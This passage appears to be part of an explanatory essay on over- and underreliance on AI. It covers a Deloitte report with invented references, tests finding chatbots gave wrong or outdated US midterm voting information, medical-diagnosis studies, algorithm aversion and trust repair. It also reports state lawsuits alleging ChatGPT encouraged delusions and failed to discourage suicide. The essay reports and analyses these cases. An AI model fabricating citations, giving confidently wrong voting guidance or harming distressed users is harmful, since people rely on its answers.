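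Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, since the citations came after the analysis, but the invented references made the rest of the report harder to believe. The department published a corrected version in October 2025. According to the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, it replaced that version with another in February 2026.

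### Voting information before the midterms

A test of seven AI products for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found that, in October 2026, 14% of their answers about when, where and how to vote in the November US midterms were wrong or outdated (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, November 2026). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Not every error would have mattered. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, gives 5.9% as the share that could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

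Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets software send questions to a model without the consumer app. The non-profit replied that it had found similar results using the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

A separate study had similar results but can't settle the dispute. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models questions about voting in ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Of the English answers, 12% were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% were incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers also used developer interfaces for every model except Meta's. They asked each question once and chose states partly because the states'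 rules had recently changed, so typical error rates may be lower.

Anthropic's objection also doesn't apply to everyone who uses its models. A local newspaper could build a voting assistant on Claude through the developer interface, and its readers might get answers without the safeguards in Anthropic's own app.

Citations would not have been a good guide to which answers to believe. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between models' citation habits and their accuracy. News Times (2026) reported that Forum AI, which tests chatbots on news and current events, said the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Links did help people judge answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but those links led to mostly accurate pages.

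The obvious place to check a chatbot's answer about voting was the website of the state or county election office. The States United Democracy Center found that chatbots often failed to send voters there, even as their answers became more accurate. In a poll described by Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might, said they would use AI itself to fact-check claims.

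Neither test followed voters, so nobody knows how many acted on a wrong answer, but the opportunities to do so grew as the election approached. About 0.5% of American conversations in the Claude app concerned elections or voting in the week described in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). On Election Day it was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and ballot measures, where voters have few other cues.

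On 14 October, Anthropic also announced that Claude would direct people with questions about voting logistics to information from the non-profit Democracy Works, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). This could help in a way that a general warning can't, because it gives voters a relevant page to open when they ask.

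### Right answers that people reject

Documented failures may overstate how common overreliance is relative to underreliance, because underreliance is harder to detect. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the other side has good reason to expose it, but when a doctor dismisses a correct suggestion from an AI, usually nobody finds out. No database lists the correct answers that people have ignored, and evidence of underreliance comes mainly from experiments, including some with professionals.

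In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers used it alone, so the doctors gained much less from it than they could have. Underreliance explains only part of this gap, because the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case and a carefully written prompt, whereas doctors might ask it only about one detail.

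Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared radiologists' use of an AI's predictions with that of an ideal decision-maker who gave each piece of evidence its proper weight. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own information and treated the two sources as more independent than they were. These mistakes cancelled out so much of the benefit of combining them that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to both.

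Doctors can do better with AI when the system is designed for collaboration. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians and an AI assess cases independently, after which the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first, compared with 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher. The summary may have helped by making doctors consider the AI's whole opinion, including parts they would not have asked about. The two diagnosis studies used different systems and scoring, so it isn't certain that the design explains their different results.

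People without medical training can lose even more. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having one of ten medical problems, work out what might be wrong and decide what kind of care to seek. Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they would normally use at home.

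In many of the conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition that the participant's answer did not include. This is underreliance in the sense that participants failed to use a right answer, although they may have overlooked it among several suggestions rather than rejected it. In other conversations, participants left out symptoms the model needed. Telling people to trust chatbots more would not fix either problem.

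How much people lose by refusing AI advice also depends on what they do instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which older language models were as useful as Google Search for learning about political issues, so a voter who searched instead would have lost little, but one who did no research at all could lose more. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made this point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), saying that most voters won't spend hours in the county clerk's office. He also said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over AI, but that the tools had since become more accurate.

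Chatbots may give better answers to some questions than people would find themselves. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine would be "ecstatic". People who refuse to use a chatbot because of its mistakes about voting deadlines could therefore miss good advice about a false rumour.

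### Using AI without trusting or checking it

Surveys suggest that many people rely on AI without being willing to trust it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). They found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% must have used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

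People can use AI without trusting it. They can use a chatbot to draft an email because they will read the email before sending it, or because their employer expects them to use the chatbot. They may also have been thinking of different systems when they answered the questions about use and trust, such as a translation app for use and a hiring program for trust.

Distrust would do less harm if it led people to check AI output, but 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work. The two groups may not fully overlap, and respondents may have forgotten some mistakes or never noticed them. Skipping a check can also be sensible when an error would be obvious or harmless. Still, the answers are consistent with experiments in which people rarely open citations.

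Use has continued to grow in some professions. In a 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students with summer jobs at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

### Trust after an error

People can lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

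People react this way only if they notice the mistakes. Jones and colleagues found that participants who never learned the right answers responded no differently to a chatbot that had always been wrong. People may therefore give up on a good system because of a few obvious errors and keep following a worse one whose errors are hard to see. Schwartz kept trusting ChatGPT after it invented its first case because the invention looked like a success.

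A confident mistake seems particularly damaging to trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had participants bet on whether an AI's answers were right. A few answers with misleading confidence levels reduced both trust and the participants' winnings. Losing trust was reasonable while the confidence levels were misleading, but trust recovered so slowly that participants kept betting too cautiously afterwards.

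Companies often respond to errors with apologies, explanations or promises. *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) compared these responses, along with denials, in an experiment where people worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. Denials worked worst and the other three worked about equally well, but none of them fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. A robot in a simple shared task is quite unlike a chatbot, and its mistakes were easy to see.

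Trust restored by an apology alone is unwarranted, because a company can apologize without fixing the problem. Microsoft's statement that it had improved Copilot's election answers is more useful, since the testers can check it by asking the same questions again. Deloitte's October apology came after its corrections, but the department still had to replace the report a second time. In November 2025, Fortune also reported fabricated research in a Deloitte report for a Canadian government.

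One system's failure can also lower people's trust in other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants about mistakes in government services. People were more likely to expect another AI to fail after an AI's mistake than to expect another official to fail after an official's mistake. They saw AI systems as more like each other than people are.

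Two chatbots with different names may run on the same model and make the same mistakes, in which case a customer let down by one should be more careful with the other. But in the October voting test, Claude's error rate was about three times ChatGPT's, so a voter who gave up on all chatbots after a bad answer from Claude would have overgeneralised. Users need to know which model a product runs on to judge whether its failure is a reason to distrust other chatbots.

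### The state suits against OpenAI

The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

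The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations. Jake Moffatt's complaint about Air Canada concerned one wrong answer, whereas the states object to the company's general claims of safety, which parents may have relied on when deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT. Parents could try the chatbot themselves, but a few ordinary conversations would show them little about how it would respond to a suicidal teenager.

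If the states win substantial damages, false claims of safety could become more expensive for companies, which would make safety claims somewhat more informative to users. But if the courts penalise only specific statements, companies could replace them with vaguer ones that reassure parents just as well and are harder to disprove. Requiring companies to publish test results for conversations with distressed teenagers would let parents, or the organisations that advise them, compare products.
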